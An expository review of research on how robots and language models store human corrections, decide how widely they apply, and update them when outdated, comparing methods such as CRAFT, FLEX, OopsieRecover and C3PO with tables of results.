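Meta-learning assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. GPL's test tasks fit this assumption closely because they combined the same kinds of room, door and block in new ways. When Co-Reyes and colleagues left certain objects, such as green triangles, out of training, the score on those objects after five corrections was 75% instead of 82%. But the agent had seen other green objects and other triangles, so the left-out objects were also new combinations of familiar features.

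The unseen tasks for LMPC were more varied, though some resembled training tasks. For example, the four-legged robot trained on "hop", and the test included "hop while turning counterclockwise". On the real robot, that task succeeded in one of four sessions both before and after training. Trotting forward, another unseen task, improved from one of four to four of four. Over eight tasks on real robots, three of which were in the training set, average success rose from 53.8% to 75%, while the average number of turns stayed at 2.9.

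The strongest evidence of transfer comes from robots that the model had never seen. Liang and colleagues trained it on sessions with three robots and tested it on two others, a pair of Kuka arms without grippers and a Kuka arm with a three-fingered hand. Each had its own programming interface, which the model knew only from the description in the prompt. LMPC-Rollouts raised success by 31.5 points over the original model, and LMPC-Skip by 18.6. The size of the gain is weak evidence about difficulty, because the researchers couldn't match the two groups of robots beforehand. Still, a model that had only memorized solutions for the first three robots would have been little help with the others.

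The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* gives examples of the limits of such transfer. μVLA, a VLA with a trained short-term memory, did better on new tasks that required remembering familiar kinds of things, but improved little on tasks that needed a different kind of memory. The survey suggests separating three tests that people often group together as "new tasks": choosing a familiar routine, combining familiar rules, and inferring an unfamiliar rule, such as which size of part belongs in which slot. GPL's results are evidence for the second at most. LMPC's unseen tasks fall somewhere between the second and the third, since users could describe a movement the model had never written code for, but the available functions had to be able to produce it.

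### What happens to Monday's correction on Tuesday

Suppose a person gives GPL five corrections on Monday, after which it completes most of a task in the six rooms. When they request the same task on Tuesday, the weights are the same and the history is empty again, so the policy performs as it did before the first correction, when it completed 6.6% of subgoals on average. It will respond to the corrections as well as it did on Monday, but somebody has to give them again. In the terms used for the drawer, the ability to use corrections transfers, but the corrections don't persist.

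LMPC is a less clear case because it was trained on corrected sessions, so those corrections might have persisted in its weights for the tasks that people had taught. But LMPC-Rollouts improved more on tasks nobody had taught. Its success on the first response rose by 17.3 points on those tasks, compared with 10.5 points on the training tasks, from 13.0% to 23.5%. The two sets of tasks weren't equally difficult, so the comparison is rough, but most of what the model learned seems to have been how to write better robot code in general.

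A builder could make GPL's corrections persist by saving its correction history and loading it in a later session. If the layout is the same, the policy would then receive the same input as before and act accordingly. Loading corrections from a different task would be riskier, because the formula gives every correction in the history equal weight, relevant or not, and the policy was never trained on irrelevant ones. A store for GPL would therefore need to select entries before loading them, as DROC does.

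Liang and colleagues propose another combination, in which the robot learns from conversation by day and the researchers fine-tune the model on those sessions at night, so that it learns faster the next day. When they tested a second round of fine-tuning, using new sessions recorded with the improved models, success on unseen tasks fell by 1.9 points for LMPC-Rollouts and 4.7 for LMPC-Skip. They think the new data were too similar to the old. One round of fine-tuning on varied sessions is therefore worthwhile, but this test gives no evidence that repeating it each night keeps making a robot easier to teach.

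They also tested retrieval and fine-tuning as alternatives, although the two can be used together. Their comparison slightly understates the benefit of retrieval, because the store held no sessions for the unseen tasks. Retrieval should help most when a user asks for something they have already taught, and fine-tuning for teachability should help most with something new.

### Models that follow corrections without practice

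GPL and LMPC both had to train a model to respond well to corrections, but in 2026 some general-purpose models can do so on a robot without training for it.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, connected GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September, to a two-armed robot through a tool for moving the arms. They didn't train the model any further. A person typed corrections while the robot was moving barbecue food. When the person asked it to move backward, it moved 4.4 cm, and when they asked for more clearance, it lifted by 12.8 cm. When they asked it to move the left arm out of the way, that arm moved 12 cm and the right one stayed still. These are selected examples, and the researchers didn't measure how often a correction worked.

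They did measure how much the model relied on its history. Across 12 tasks with three trials each, it succeeded in 2 of 36 trials when it saw only the current scene and in 19 when it also saw its earlier observations, actions and results. The benefit of history varied a lot between models. On three tasks with small objects, such as picking up keys, history raised GPT-6 Astra's successes from 0 to 8 of 9 trials and those of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 from 0 to 4. OpenAI's Sol 5.6 had one success without history and none with it.

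However well these models adapt, they forget in the same way as GPL. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulation with its coordinate directions reversed without warning. It still picked up the object in four of eight scenes. In one successful run, the model noted that it had forward and backward the wrong way round. The researchers carried nothing over between runs, so the model would have to work this out again in the next one.

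Zhang and colleagues also found that adding old experience to the input can lower success. They gave the model one demonstration of the same task in a different layout. Across 340 pairs of tasks and layouts, the success rate was 22.9% without a demonstration, 17.9% with one given as images and gripper positions, and 12.9% with one described in text. They suggest the model may have copied positions that fit only the example's layout, much like the robot that saved the drawer handle's coordinates. A store of corrected episodes would put similar material into the prompt, though demonstrations aren't corrections.

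Zeng and colleagues' system, LEXP, combines an adaptable model with a second module that extracts and stores lessons from what happened, records when each one applies, and uses the relevant ones to advise the model before its next action. LEXP succeeded in 23 of 36 trials, four more than the model with history alone. On three of the tasks, removing the stored lessons cut successes from 7 of 9 to 3 of 9. In one series of attempts, the robot had to pick up bread with tongs and couldn't see their tips. It first moved to get a better view after 333 seconds. In the next two attempts, with the lesson stored, it moved a free arm's camera into position after 88 and 83 seconds.

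These results are encouraging, but the lessons in LEXP came from the robot's own attempts, not from what people told it. The lessons could also come from earlier in the same attempt, so the drop from 7 to 3 doesn't show how much they helped from one attempt to the next. ARCHITECT is closer to a person correcting a robot. Chen and colleagues switched human corrections and the skill library on and off separately, so the two abilities can be told apart. Skills stored from the cup task helped with the pasta box even when nobody corrected the robot.

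Training in advance still matters for robots that run on a VLA, because many of these policies respond poorly to words they could ignore during training. The survey's account of ICRT, a policy that takes demonstrations as part of its input, suggests what the training data need. ICRT made no progress on the test tasks when trained only on DROID, a large general collection of robot recordings. The survey links ICRT's ability to use demonstrations to training scenes in which several tasks were possible, so the policy needed the demonstration to know which task to do. GPL's training was similar, since the policy needed the corrections as well as the instruction to determine the right action. To train a VLA to follow "a little to the right", a builder could record the same scene with different corrections, each followed by the movement it calls for.

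## Deciding how far a correction should apply

A robot can store a correction, retrieve it and act on it, and still apply it in the wrong places. In *CRAFT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the words alone don't determine where the correction applies. A robot brings water to someone working at a table and sets the glass beside a laptop, near the table's edge. The person says, "Not there." The household's rule is to keep drinks away from the laptop, but nobody has told the robot this, and "keep drinks away from the edge" would explain the objection just as well.

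On the next delivery, the laptop is in the middle of the table. The spot where the robot put the drink before is now acceptable if the correction meant keeping drinks away from the laptop, but not if it meant keeping them away from the edge. A robot that applies the correction only to the original arrangement will eventually put a drink next to the laptop again, while one that stops putting drinks anywhere on the table leaves the person to fetch their own water.

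### What one rejection can settle

CRAFT includes a rule learner that gives each candidate rule h a weight w_h, which is the current probability that h is the household's rule. After each verdict, the weights change by

w_h ← w_h · ℓ_h / Σₖ w_k · ℓ_k,

where ℓ_h is 0.95 if rule h agrees with the verdict and 0.05 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all rules k. The 5% allows for noise, such as a camera misjudging where the glass is. Suppose there are only two candidate rules and each starts at 0.5.

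| What happens | Laptop rule predicts | Edge rule predicts | Weight of the laptop rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass beside the laptop and near the edge, rejected | Rejection | Rejection | 0.5 |
| Laptop now in the middle, glass at the old spot, accepted | Acceptance | Rejection | 0.95 |
| Another glass near the edge and far from the laptop, accepted | Acceptance | Rejection | 0.997 |

The rejection leaves the weights equal because both rules predicted it. After the first acceptance, the weight of the laptop rule is 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95. If the person had rejected the old spot again, the edge rule would have reached 0.95 instead.

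The robot gets feedback only on the spot it used. If it puts the second glass far from both the laptop and the edge, both rules predict acceptance and the weights stay at 0.5. As long as the robot can find such spots, it never learns which rule is right and doesn't need to. Once the table is too crowded, it has to risk a mistake or ask. In CRAFT, asking carries a penalty, but the answer covers every possible spot on the table.

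Real households have more than two possible rules, and the rule learner in CRAFT considers about 1,800 at each site. Even the laptop rule might have the wrong scope. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. A robot could learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects". The first rule would let the robot carry coffee over a phone, and would make it detour around the laptop even when carrying a dry towel.

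### Asking a language model what the person meant

Most corrections contain more than a judgment that the robot did something wrong. Someone who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" also names the object and gives the reason. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, Lee, Dennler and colleagues (2026) use a language model to infer from such wording, as soon as the person speaks, how far the correction should apply.

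Their system, FLEX, scores each possible movement τ by

R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ),

where Φ is a list of features and θ is a list of weights. A feature is a measurable quantity, such as the gripper's distance from the laptop, added up over the whole movement. The robot learns θ from demonstrations, and corrections change only Φ. The words therefore determine what matters, and the demonstrations determine how much.

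For each correction, GPT-4o goes through three operations in a fixed order:

1. Add. The model judges whether the existing features already explain the correction. If they don't, it proposes a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code that computes it.
2. Generalize. The model states the purpose of the correction in at most two sentences. It then decides whether to widen each feature to a property that other objects share, for example from the laptop to all electronics.
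3. Mask. The model goes through the features one at a time and removes those that the robot no longer needs.

Generalizing a correction depends on properties that the researchers listed for each object. The laptop is "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone is "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". Widening the feature to metal objects would also protect the phone, but it would make the robot avoid a steel spoon. A real robot would have to produce such a list itself, which Lee and colleagues didn't test.

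The first test of FLEX used a small grid, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal after a correction such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove." A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst. Each of seven scenarios needed a different combination of the operations. The comparison methods either only added features (ALGAE), only removed them from a long list (MFE), or asked the model for a complete new list in one request.

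| Method | Only adding needed | Only generalizing needed | Only masking needed | All three needed | Mean of the seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| MFE | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| One request for a new list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The appendix shows a weakness in this test. Two scenarios start from the same features and use the same sentence about the stove, but the researchers expected the result "stove" in one and "every heat source" in the other. FLEX scored 1.00 and 0.99. Either the model could infer the right scope from the scene description, or the score didn't penalize the wrong one.

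Lee and colleagues also tested each operation by itself 105 times. Adding produced wrong edits in 8.6% of trials, generalizing in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would leave at least one wrong edit, which matters for a robot that people correct every day.

A second set of tests used sequences of five corrections with a simulated Franka arm. In one sequence, the robot is carrying coffee and the user, who wrongly thinks the bowl matters, says "Go near the bowl." The user then says "Don't spill on my laptop." When the bowl appears close to the laptop, the two features pull the arm in opposite directions, and the user says "Wait, ignore the bowl now." In the fourth scene, a phone lies next to the laptop. The robot avoids the phone only because its path around the laptop also goes around the phone, so the user sees nothing to correct. The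 error shows up in the fifth scene, where only the phone is left.

FLEX learned the intended preference after one or two corrections and kept its high score in all five scenes, so it apparently generalized from "laptop" to electronics before anyone mentioned the phone. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated because they picked up irrelevant features and overfit to the latest scene.

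Twelve people then typed their own corrections to the simulated arm. They rated FLEX above ALGAE on performing the task, understanding what they meant, and leaving alone the parts of the task they hadn't wanted to change. That last rating is one of the few direct measurements of unwanted carryover in this literature, but it is an opinion, and FLEX's lead over MFE on it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074). The researchers also chose the preference that participants were correcting the robot toward. When Lee and colleagues combined these typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real Franka arm, FLEX still learned the intended preference.

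Most people share the preferences in these tests, such as keeping coffee away from electronics and candles away from tissues. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails for personal or surprising preferences. Someone who worries about a borrowed laptop but not about their own old phone might say "don't spill on my laptop," and so might someone who worries about all their electronics. FLEX also ignores degree, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no effect on how strongly the robot avoids it.

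### Similar objects and similar purposes

GIFT directly compares generalizing by purpose with generalizing by similarity, although its robots learn from demonstrations rather than corrections. A person shows the robot how to pack a paintbrush. GPT-4o compares the demonstration with movements the person didn't prefer and summarizes the intent, for example "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the model identifies which ones play the same role.

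Amin and colleagues compared this with methods based on similarity of appearance and similarity of names. A broomstick looks like a paintbrush and a toothbrush has a similar name, but the person would want molding clay packed, which resembles a paintbrush in neither way. The researchers counted false positives, where the robot included an irrelevant object, and false negatives, where it left out a relevant one. They gave the similarity methods an advantage by using the cutoff that worked best on the test objects, which no builder could know in advance. Moving the cutoff reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

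GIFT predicted which of two movements the person would prefer about 20% better than the next-best method on the two harder tasks and 7% better on the two easier ones. DROC's comparison of photographs and MEMO's comparison of names (see "Merging many corrections into general skills") have the same weakness as GIFT's baselines, at least for corrections about preferences. Appearance is a more sensible guide for a skill such as grasping a bar handle. Amin and colleagues warn that the intents the language model infers can vary unpredictably in how abstract they are, and their system doesn't detect when an inference is uncertain.

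### Writing a condition and checking it against the correction

CorrectVLA replayed a corrective push in every later attempt, and on one task it broke more attempts than it fixed. Its developers, Kwon and colleagues, call it an open problem to preserve the intent of a correction beyond the situation in which someone said it. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) works on this problem for VLAs by attaching a condition to each correction.

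In their system a person takes control of the arm, guides it through the right motion, hands control back and describes the problem, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns this into a small program,

C = G · (K + λT).

G is the gate, which equals 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise. K measures how far the robot is from what the person asked for, T keeps the robot making progress on the task, and λ balances the two. For the mug, G would be 1 only near the plate, and K would grow as the mug tilts. When G · K passes a threshold, the VLA proposes several movements and the system predicts where each would lead. The robot then carries out the one with the lowest cost, with no change to the VLA's weights.

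The recording of the correction is used to test the program. G · K must be higher on average just before the person took over than during the correction. If the VLA continued the task afterwards, G · K must also be higher just before the takeover than during that later stretch, because the person letting the VLA carry on is treated as evidence that it needed no further correction. If a program fails, the model revises it.

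The threshold favors applying a correction broadly. Bahety and colleagues set it to the lowest value that G · K took, while the gate was open, in the moments before any recorded takeover, so that the system would react in all those cases. They say that passing the checks doesn't guarantee that the program captures what the person meant.

With three to six corrections for each of three tasks, a real arm completed 61.0% of task stages on average, up from 35.1%. The improvement was statistically clear in the original arrangement and in new scenes, but not when only the objects' positions had changed. In simulation, eight language corrections raised success at placing a mug in a coffee machine to 84%, compared with 28% for fine-tuning on at least as many physical corrections. Success didn't fall as the researchers added more language corrections, up to 30, which is indirect evidence that stored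 corrections weren't interfering with one another.

In another test, the system learned from one correction to avoid hitting the machine's steam handle. The researchers then steered the arm toward the handle in ten new scenes, and the system prevented the collision every time. As in the DROC experiments, though, the correction should have applied in every trial, so the test could not show whether the system would also apply it where it shouldn't.

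### Letting past accuracy decide

FLEX and OopsieRecover both decide how far a correction applies once, when they process it. CRAFT decides again each time the robot is about to act. Its scope ladder uses several predictors of whether an action is acceptable and relies most on whichever has been right so far.

CRAFT is entirely simulated. Each site is a tabletop with a hidden rule, and the robot has to choose which object to move or where to put it. A program then tells the robot whether its choice was acceptable but not why, so a correction contains no more information than "Not there." If the movement fails, the robot receives no verdict. Withholding the verdict in these cases is worth copying, because a robot that drops a glass on the way could otherwise conclude that it had chosen the wrong spot.

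Three predictors estimate the probability that an action is acceptable:

- Memory finds the three most similar earlier scenes in which the robot received a verdict on that action, and counts the closest most heavily.
- The rule learner adds up the weights of all the rules that would allow the action.
- A simple statistical model (logistic regression), fitted separately for each action, can pick up patterns that aren't on the list of rules.

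The ladder combines them as

p(a) = Σ_c ω_c · p_c(a), with ω_c ∝ π_c · Πᵢ p_c(yᵢ).

Here p_c(a) is predictor c's estimate for action a, and p_c(yᵢ) is the probability c assigned to the i-th verdict before the robot heard it. The starting weights π are 0.6 for the rules and 0.2 for each of the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rules gave each of three past verdicts a probability of 0.9 and memory gave each 0.6. The statistical model was right twice and wrong once, which counts as 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying these and rescaling gives weights of 0.86 for the rules, 0.08 for memory and 0.06 for the statistical model. If the rules put a new spot at 0.2, memory at 0.9 and the statistical model at 1, the combined estimate is 0.30. The robot doesn't use a spot with an estimate below 0.5. If its best option lies between 0.25 and 0.75 and it has a question left, it asks.

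One exception gives the ladder its name. If the robot has already received a verdict on this action in a nearly identical scene, memory decides alone:

p(a) = p_memory(a) if some recorded scene lies closer than 0.01, and the combined estimate otherwise.

The distance compares image features and is 0 when they are identical. The exception exists because the rules rely on the camera system's output, which misplaces objects by a median of about 4 cm. A rule can therefore give the wrong result every time the same scene comes back, whereas memory only has to retrieve what the person said there.

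### Results at 150 simulated sites

Zhang and colleagues fixed their analysis plan before collecting data and ran 36 scored jobs at each of 150 new sites. An acceptable action earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and not acting or failing physically scores 0. Asking a question subtracts half a point. Utility is the average score per job. In one condition every scene was new, and in the other about 62% of jobs repeated an earlier scene.

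| Method | Utility, new scenes | Utility, with repeats | Wrong actions per 100 jobs, new scenes | Wrong actions per 100 jobs, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious memory, which acts only on a close match | 0.408 | 0.474 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Correction memory | 0.490 | 0.597 | 15.1 | 9.4 |
| Scope ladder | 0.564 | 0.650 | 12.4 | 6.9 |
| Correction memory, may ask | 0.532 | 0.651 | 13.0 | 7.1 |
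| Scope ladder, may ask | 0.583 | 0.681 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Knows the true rule | 0.864 | 0.853 | – | – |

In new scenes, the ladder scored 0.074 higher than correction memory (95% interval 0.042 to 0.108). Over 36 jobs, that is between one and two more acceptable actions and one fewer wrong action. When both methods could ask questions, the ladder still did better while asking fewer in new scenes, 1.65 per site compared with 2.79 for correction memory.

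The cautious memory applied corrections too narrowly. It made the fewest wrong actions but had the lowest utility, because it held off in 16.9 of 36 jobs. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in earlier simulations, where a robot arm had to decide whether to reuse a different grasp it had adopted after failing with a slippery object. Two memories that required evidence before reusing a repair completed 32 and 34 of 48 tasks, while one without that requirement completed 41.

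In a separate study of the components at another 150 sites, the rules helped in new scenes and the exception for near-identical scenes helped in repeated ones. In new scenes, the rules and the statistical model without any memory scored 0.551, against 0.492 for correction memory. In repeated scenes they scored 0.621, against 0.653 for correction memory. Combining all three without the exception scored 0.656 in repeated scenes, about the same as correction memory, and the full ladder, which includes the exception, scored 0.699.

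Better vision would help more than better reasoning about how far a correction should apply. Giving the rules and the statistical model the true positions and colors of objects raised their score in new scenes from 0.551 to 0.682, a gain nearly twice the ladder's lead over memory.

The rule generator and the robot's rule list use the same kinds of rules, such as "nearest" or "the blue one", which gives the ladder an advantage. To limit this, the researchers removed the family containing the true rule from the robot's list. The ladder's lead shrank to 0.022 on separately written rules that the full list couldn't express.

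CRAFT's approach could be combined with a language model's reading of the words. Suppose that, given "Not there, you'll ruin my work", the model assigns the laptop rule a starting weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5. One acceptance at the old spot then raises it to 0.99. If the model had wrongly started it at 0.2, the same acceptance would still raise it to 0.83, so a wrong guess would do limited harm. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this by adding an 8-billion-parameter language model as another source of rules. Utility in new scenes fell by 0.039, though the interval just includes zero, and they haven't tried a larger model in that role.

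### When the rule changes

The exception for near-identical scenes can hurt performance if the household changes its mind. In some runs the hidden rule changed halfway through without notice. With repeated scenes and no questions allowed, the ladder scored 0.298 after the change and correction memory scored 0.317, because the ladder kept applying verdicts given under the old rule. When both could ask questions, they did equally well. When every scene was new, so that neither could directly reuse an outdated verdict, the ladder with questions led by 0.167.

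A simple fix is to delete earlier approvals of an action when the person rejects it in a scene that looks the same to the robot. In another study with repeats, the ladder's score after a rule change rose from 0.351 to 0.378 with this fix. That is about 5% of the way to 0.883, the score of a robot that knows the new rule.

Rules can go out of date too. In a demonstration with a simulated arm, the robot had to put a bowl on a white plate for six jobs, and then on a blue plate. After the change, it used the white plate three more times, and the person's objections lowered its confidence in the old rule only to about 0.84. The robot never asked a question because it would do so only if its confidence fell below 0.75. When a person has approved a rule many times, the formula treats the first contradictions as probable noise.

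### Comparisons with language-model agents

The researchers also compared the ladder with three agents that use gpt-6.1-sol, a 2026 language model, in a simulation where an R1 robot pushes one of three or four objects on a table. One agent kept its own examples and editable notes, and another was an adaptation of DROC. The third used the planning loop of CarryOn, which stores facts about the user and the scene and can revise them later (see "Replacing outdated corrections and questioning wrong ones"). Each method did 120 scored jobs in six series, and the rule changed partway through three of the series. They ran the ladder twice because the test with CarryOn used new scenes.

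| Method | Jobs completed acceptably, of 120 | Wrong actions started | Questions asked | Completed after a rule change, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope ladder, first run | 96 | 13 | 6 | 21 |
| Agent with examples and notes | 94 | 9 | 11 | 23 |
| Adapted DROC | 93 | 13 | 12 | 19 |
| Scope ladder, second run | 96 | 12 | 7 | 17 |
| Adapted CarryOn | 90 | 9 | 17 | 22 |

The totals are too close to rank the methods, and six series are too few for a statistical test. Two of the three language-model agents started fewer wrong actions than the ladder and handled changed rules better, but all three asked more questions. Which is better depends on how heavily questions are penalized. If the penalty for a question is less than 0.4 of an acceptable job, the agent with notes scores higher than the ladder in the first run.

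The agents had 60 seconds per decision. The agent with notes missed this limit seven times and CarryOn missed it nine times, which partly explains their lower totals. In the second run, the ladder made all its predictions in under a second, while CarryOn took 67 minutes.

DROC is designed to extract lessons from what people say, but in this comparison it received only yes or no. It also ran on the same six series after the ladder's results were known, and the ladder didn't run again alongside it. The result suggests that a list of distilled rules can do about as well as the ladder when feedback is sparse.

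### Feedback that spreads through a model's weights

When a builder corrects a robot by fine-tuning, they can't attach a condition to the correction or directly see how widely it applies. The best measurements of how far such feedback spreads come from text-generating language models rather than robots. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied feedback that should apply only sometimes, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model fine-tuned on this feedback might also drop emojis from messages to friends.

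The C3PO method turns one sentence of feedback into training data. GPT-4 first lists kinds of requests to which the feedback could apply. For each kind, it then writes in-scope prompts, where the feedback applies, and near-scope prompts, which look related but fall outside the feedback's scope. If the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code only, "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in scope and "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" is near scope. Out-of-scope prompts, such as a question about the Haitian revolution, come from a general collection.

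The model that is to learn the feedback answers all of these as it normally would, and then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimizes

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near-scope).

The first term uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the revised answers more likely and the original ones less likely, compared with the starting model. The other two terms train the model to imitate its own original answers, which preserves its behavior where the feedback doesn't apply. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of these two terms.

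Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The in-scope score measures how much better the model follows the feedback than before, with a maximum of 1. The outside score measures how much its behavior changes, in either direction, on prompts where it should stay the same, so 0 is ideal. The combined score averages the in-scope score and one minus the outside score.

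| Method | In-scope score | Outside score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Imitating revised answers, plus unchanged answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
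| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

The model followed feedback best when the prompt included it with an instruction to use it only where relevant, but this also changed the model's behavior a great deal where the feedback didn't apply. Asking the model to reason first reduced both effects, so it mostly became more reluctant to use the feedback at all. Training with DPO only on cases where the feedback applied also changed behavior widely in other cases. C3PO kept most of the benefit and removed most of the unwanted change.

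The researchers also trained a separate small set of added weights for each of two pieces of feedback, then summed the two sets. Across ten such pairs, the model followed both pieces almost as well as it had followed each alone, and the feedback spread no further than before. The test combined only two pieces at a time, so it doesn't show what happens with fifty corrections, but separate sets of weights would let a builder remove one correction without retraining the rest.

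Later work suggests that larger models haven't solved the problem with prompts. *OP-Bench* (2026) finds that memory systems for chatbots retrieve entries even when they are completely irrelevant, and that the models attend more to these memories than to the user's question. Irrelevant entries had also spoiled "Pour the can" for MEMO's robot. *BenchPreS* (2026) finds that the models that apply stored preferences most reliably where they fit also misapply them most where they don't. It explains this by proposing that the models treat a preference as a general instruction and differ only in how strongly they follow it. More reasoning and better prompts shift this balance but don't remove the problem.

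*PairPref* (2026) found that models often pick the right reply when choosing between two, but when they write their own, they apply the preference both where it belongs and where it doesn't. Their judgment in choosing doesn't carry over into what they write. This gives builders another reason to make selection a separate step, which should also judge whether a correction applies.

The evidence is mixed on whether training can limit how far a correction spreads. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studies how a trained style of behavior spreads from one subject area to another. It finds that when training updates the whole network, adjusting the usual settings or adding regularization generally can't reduce the spread without also reducing how well the model learns the wanted behavior. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that preserving the model's default behavior during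 training confines what it learns to the training context. C3PO's results fit this finding, since its near-scope and out-of-scope examples preserve default behavior. Examples of what should stay the same seem to limit the spread better than a general penalty on change.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts before training on it. A part can be a requirement that any good answer to the task must meet, a refinement that holds only under certain conditions, or something that gives no reliable direction. Requirements go into one set of added weights, which becomes the model's default. Refinements go into another set, which learns to supply them only where they apply. In "You should open the drawer first, and use the top one for my things," opening the drawer first would be a requirement and using the top one would be a refinement.

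Nobody has yet run C3PO's comparison on a robot. OLAF, *Yell At Your Robot* and CoachSI mix old demonstrations into their training, which probably has an effect similar to the out-of-scope prompts, but the researchers chose those demonstrations for other reasons. Near-scope examples for "open the drawer first" would be recordings in which the scissors go on top of the cabinet or the drawer is already open, each paired with the robot's normal behavior.

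## Replacing outdated corrections and questioning wrong ones

A robot can apply a correction in exactly the situations the person meant and still do the wrong thing, because the correction is outdated or was wrong from the start. Someone who told the robot to leave out the ham may start eating meat again, or someone may move the bread from one covered box to another. A person may also mistakenly send the robot to a cabinet for a saltshaker that isn't there. In each case, a robot that keeps following the correction will repeat the error. The person can announce a change of mind, and a camera can show that the bread has moved. Mistaken corrections are harder to handle because the robot has to doubt what someone told it.

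### When the person changes their mind

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a robot assistant that stores its knowledge in text files. Each user has a profile made of keys and values, such as "diet: vegetarian". Writing a new value under an existing key replaces the old one, and a delete operation removes an entry the user has taken back. The language model that plans the robot's steps can write to the profile during a conversation. After the task, another model checks the conversation for lasting facts the planner missed.

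Both models have to judge whether a remark is meant to last. Under their instructions, they should add "always cook 2 eggs from now on" to the profile but apply "I don't want meat today" only to the current task, where it overrides the profile.

Replacing values by key can miss related entries. Suppose a profile contains "diet: vegetarian" and, under another key, "sandwich: toast and lettuce". If the user starts eating meat again, the new value overwrites the diet entry but not the sandwich entry. The planner's instructions are to delete entries that a new fact has made obsolete, but it has to notice that the two entries are related. MEMO merges corrections by favoring advice that agrees with code that worked, which wouldn't help here because the robot can make a sandwich with or without meat.

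Wang and colleagues tested this on a real arm with toast, lettuce and ham. A user mentioned their diet among unrelated remarks, the researchers restarted the program, and the user then asked only for a sandwich. The planner chose all 24 steps correctly. After the diet changed in another conversation, it chose 20 of 24 correctly, so revising a preference was somewhat harder than remembering one.

In a shared home, corrections may also contradict each other because they come from different people. CarryOn's planner receives every user's profile and has to apply only the speaker's. In a test where two people had registered different packing habits, 16 of 18 steps suited the person asking.

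### When the scene changes

CarryOn keeps a separate memory of the scene, with one entry for what is in each place, such as "carrot" for the frying pan under the pink lid. When the robot uncovers something new or finds a remembered place empty, the software rejects the planner's next plan unless it updates this memory. This is safer than relying on a prompt to tell the planner to make the update, because the planner may not follow it.

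In one demonstration, a vegetarian user asked for food. The robot's scene memory listed a carrot under a lid, but the researchers had put meat there. After lifting the lid, the robot replaced the outdated entry but still followed the user's dietary preference by declining to serve the meat.

In a larger simulated test without any arm movement, the planner chose which of four places to search for an object. With correct locations in memory, it chose the right place for all 88 text requests, up from 77 without memory, and its median time fell from 28.6 to 7.0 seconds. The researchers then moved the objects and left the old locations in memory. A correction counted only if the planner wrote the new location and removed the old one. It did both in 76 of 88 trials when the request named the object and in 77 of 88 when the request used a photograph. On the next request, it chose the right place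 in 83 and 85 trials, respectively.

Some follow-up requests therefore succeeded even though the memory was still partly wrong. The leftover entries could cause problems later, but the test didn't measure this. The real robot got 9 of 12 steps right after the researchers swapped ingredients under the lids, compared with 12 of 12 with an accurate memory and 8 of 10 with no memory.

A robot can look for outdated entries instead of waiting to come across them. *SPARK* (2026) describes one that looks for likely errors in its stored map of a building, revisits those places and replaces the wrong entries.

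Overwriting has a drawback if the change is temporary. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated households in which a resident fell ill, recovered and fell ill again. During an illness, a glass might usually be on the bedroom nightstand instead of in the kitchen. Some versions of the robot kept a record of every time it saw an object, while others had a language model rewrite a summary each night.

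A simple rule that tried the most recent room first started 59 percentage points fewer of its searches in the right room on the first day of the first illness. At the start of the second illness, the drop was 31 points. For one of the methods that kept only summaries, the drops were 51 and 48 points. The simple rule lost its advantage when the researchers deleted all sightings from the first illness. Only three households went through both illnesses, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

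The summaries recorded where objects had moved but not why. Of 426 notes that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness, none mentioned that anyone was sick. These were the robot's own observations, but corrections can be temporary in the same way. "Bring my tea to the bedroom" may stop applying when the person recovers and apply again if they fall ill next winter. Marking such an entry as inactive, with its date and any reason the person gave, would be better than erasing it.

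### Which events should trigger a recheck

*In-Context Learning for Robots* divides what a robot learns during use into four kinds, each of which needs rechecking after different events. The household examples here are invented.

| What the lesson concerns | Household example | Recheck after |
|---|---|---|
| What the task requires | Put out the plates before the cups | A new task or a new correction |
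| Which object or stage it refers to | "That one", said about a particular mug | A change of object or a new stage of the task |
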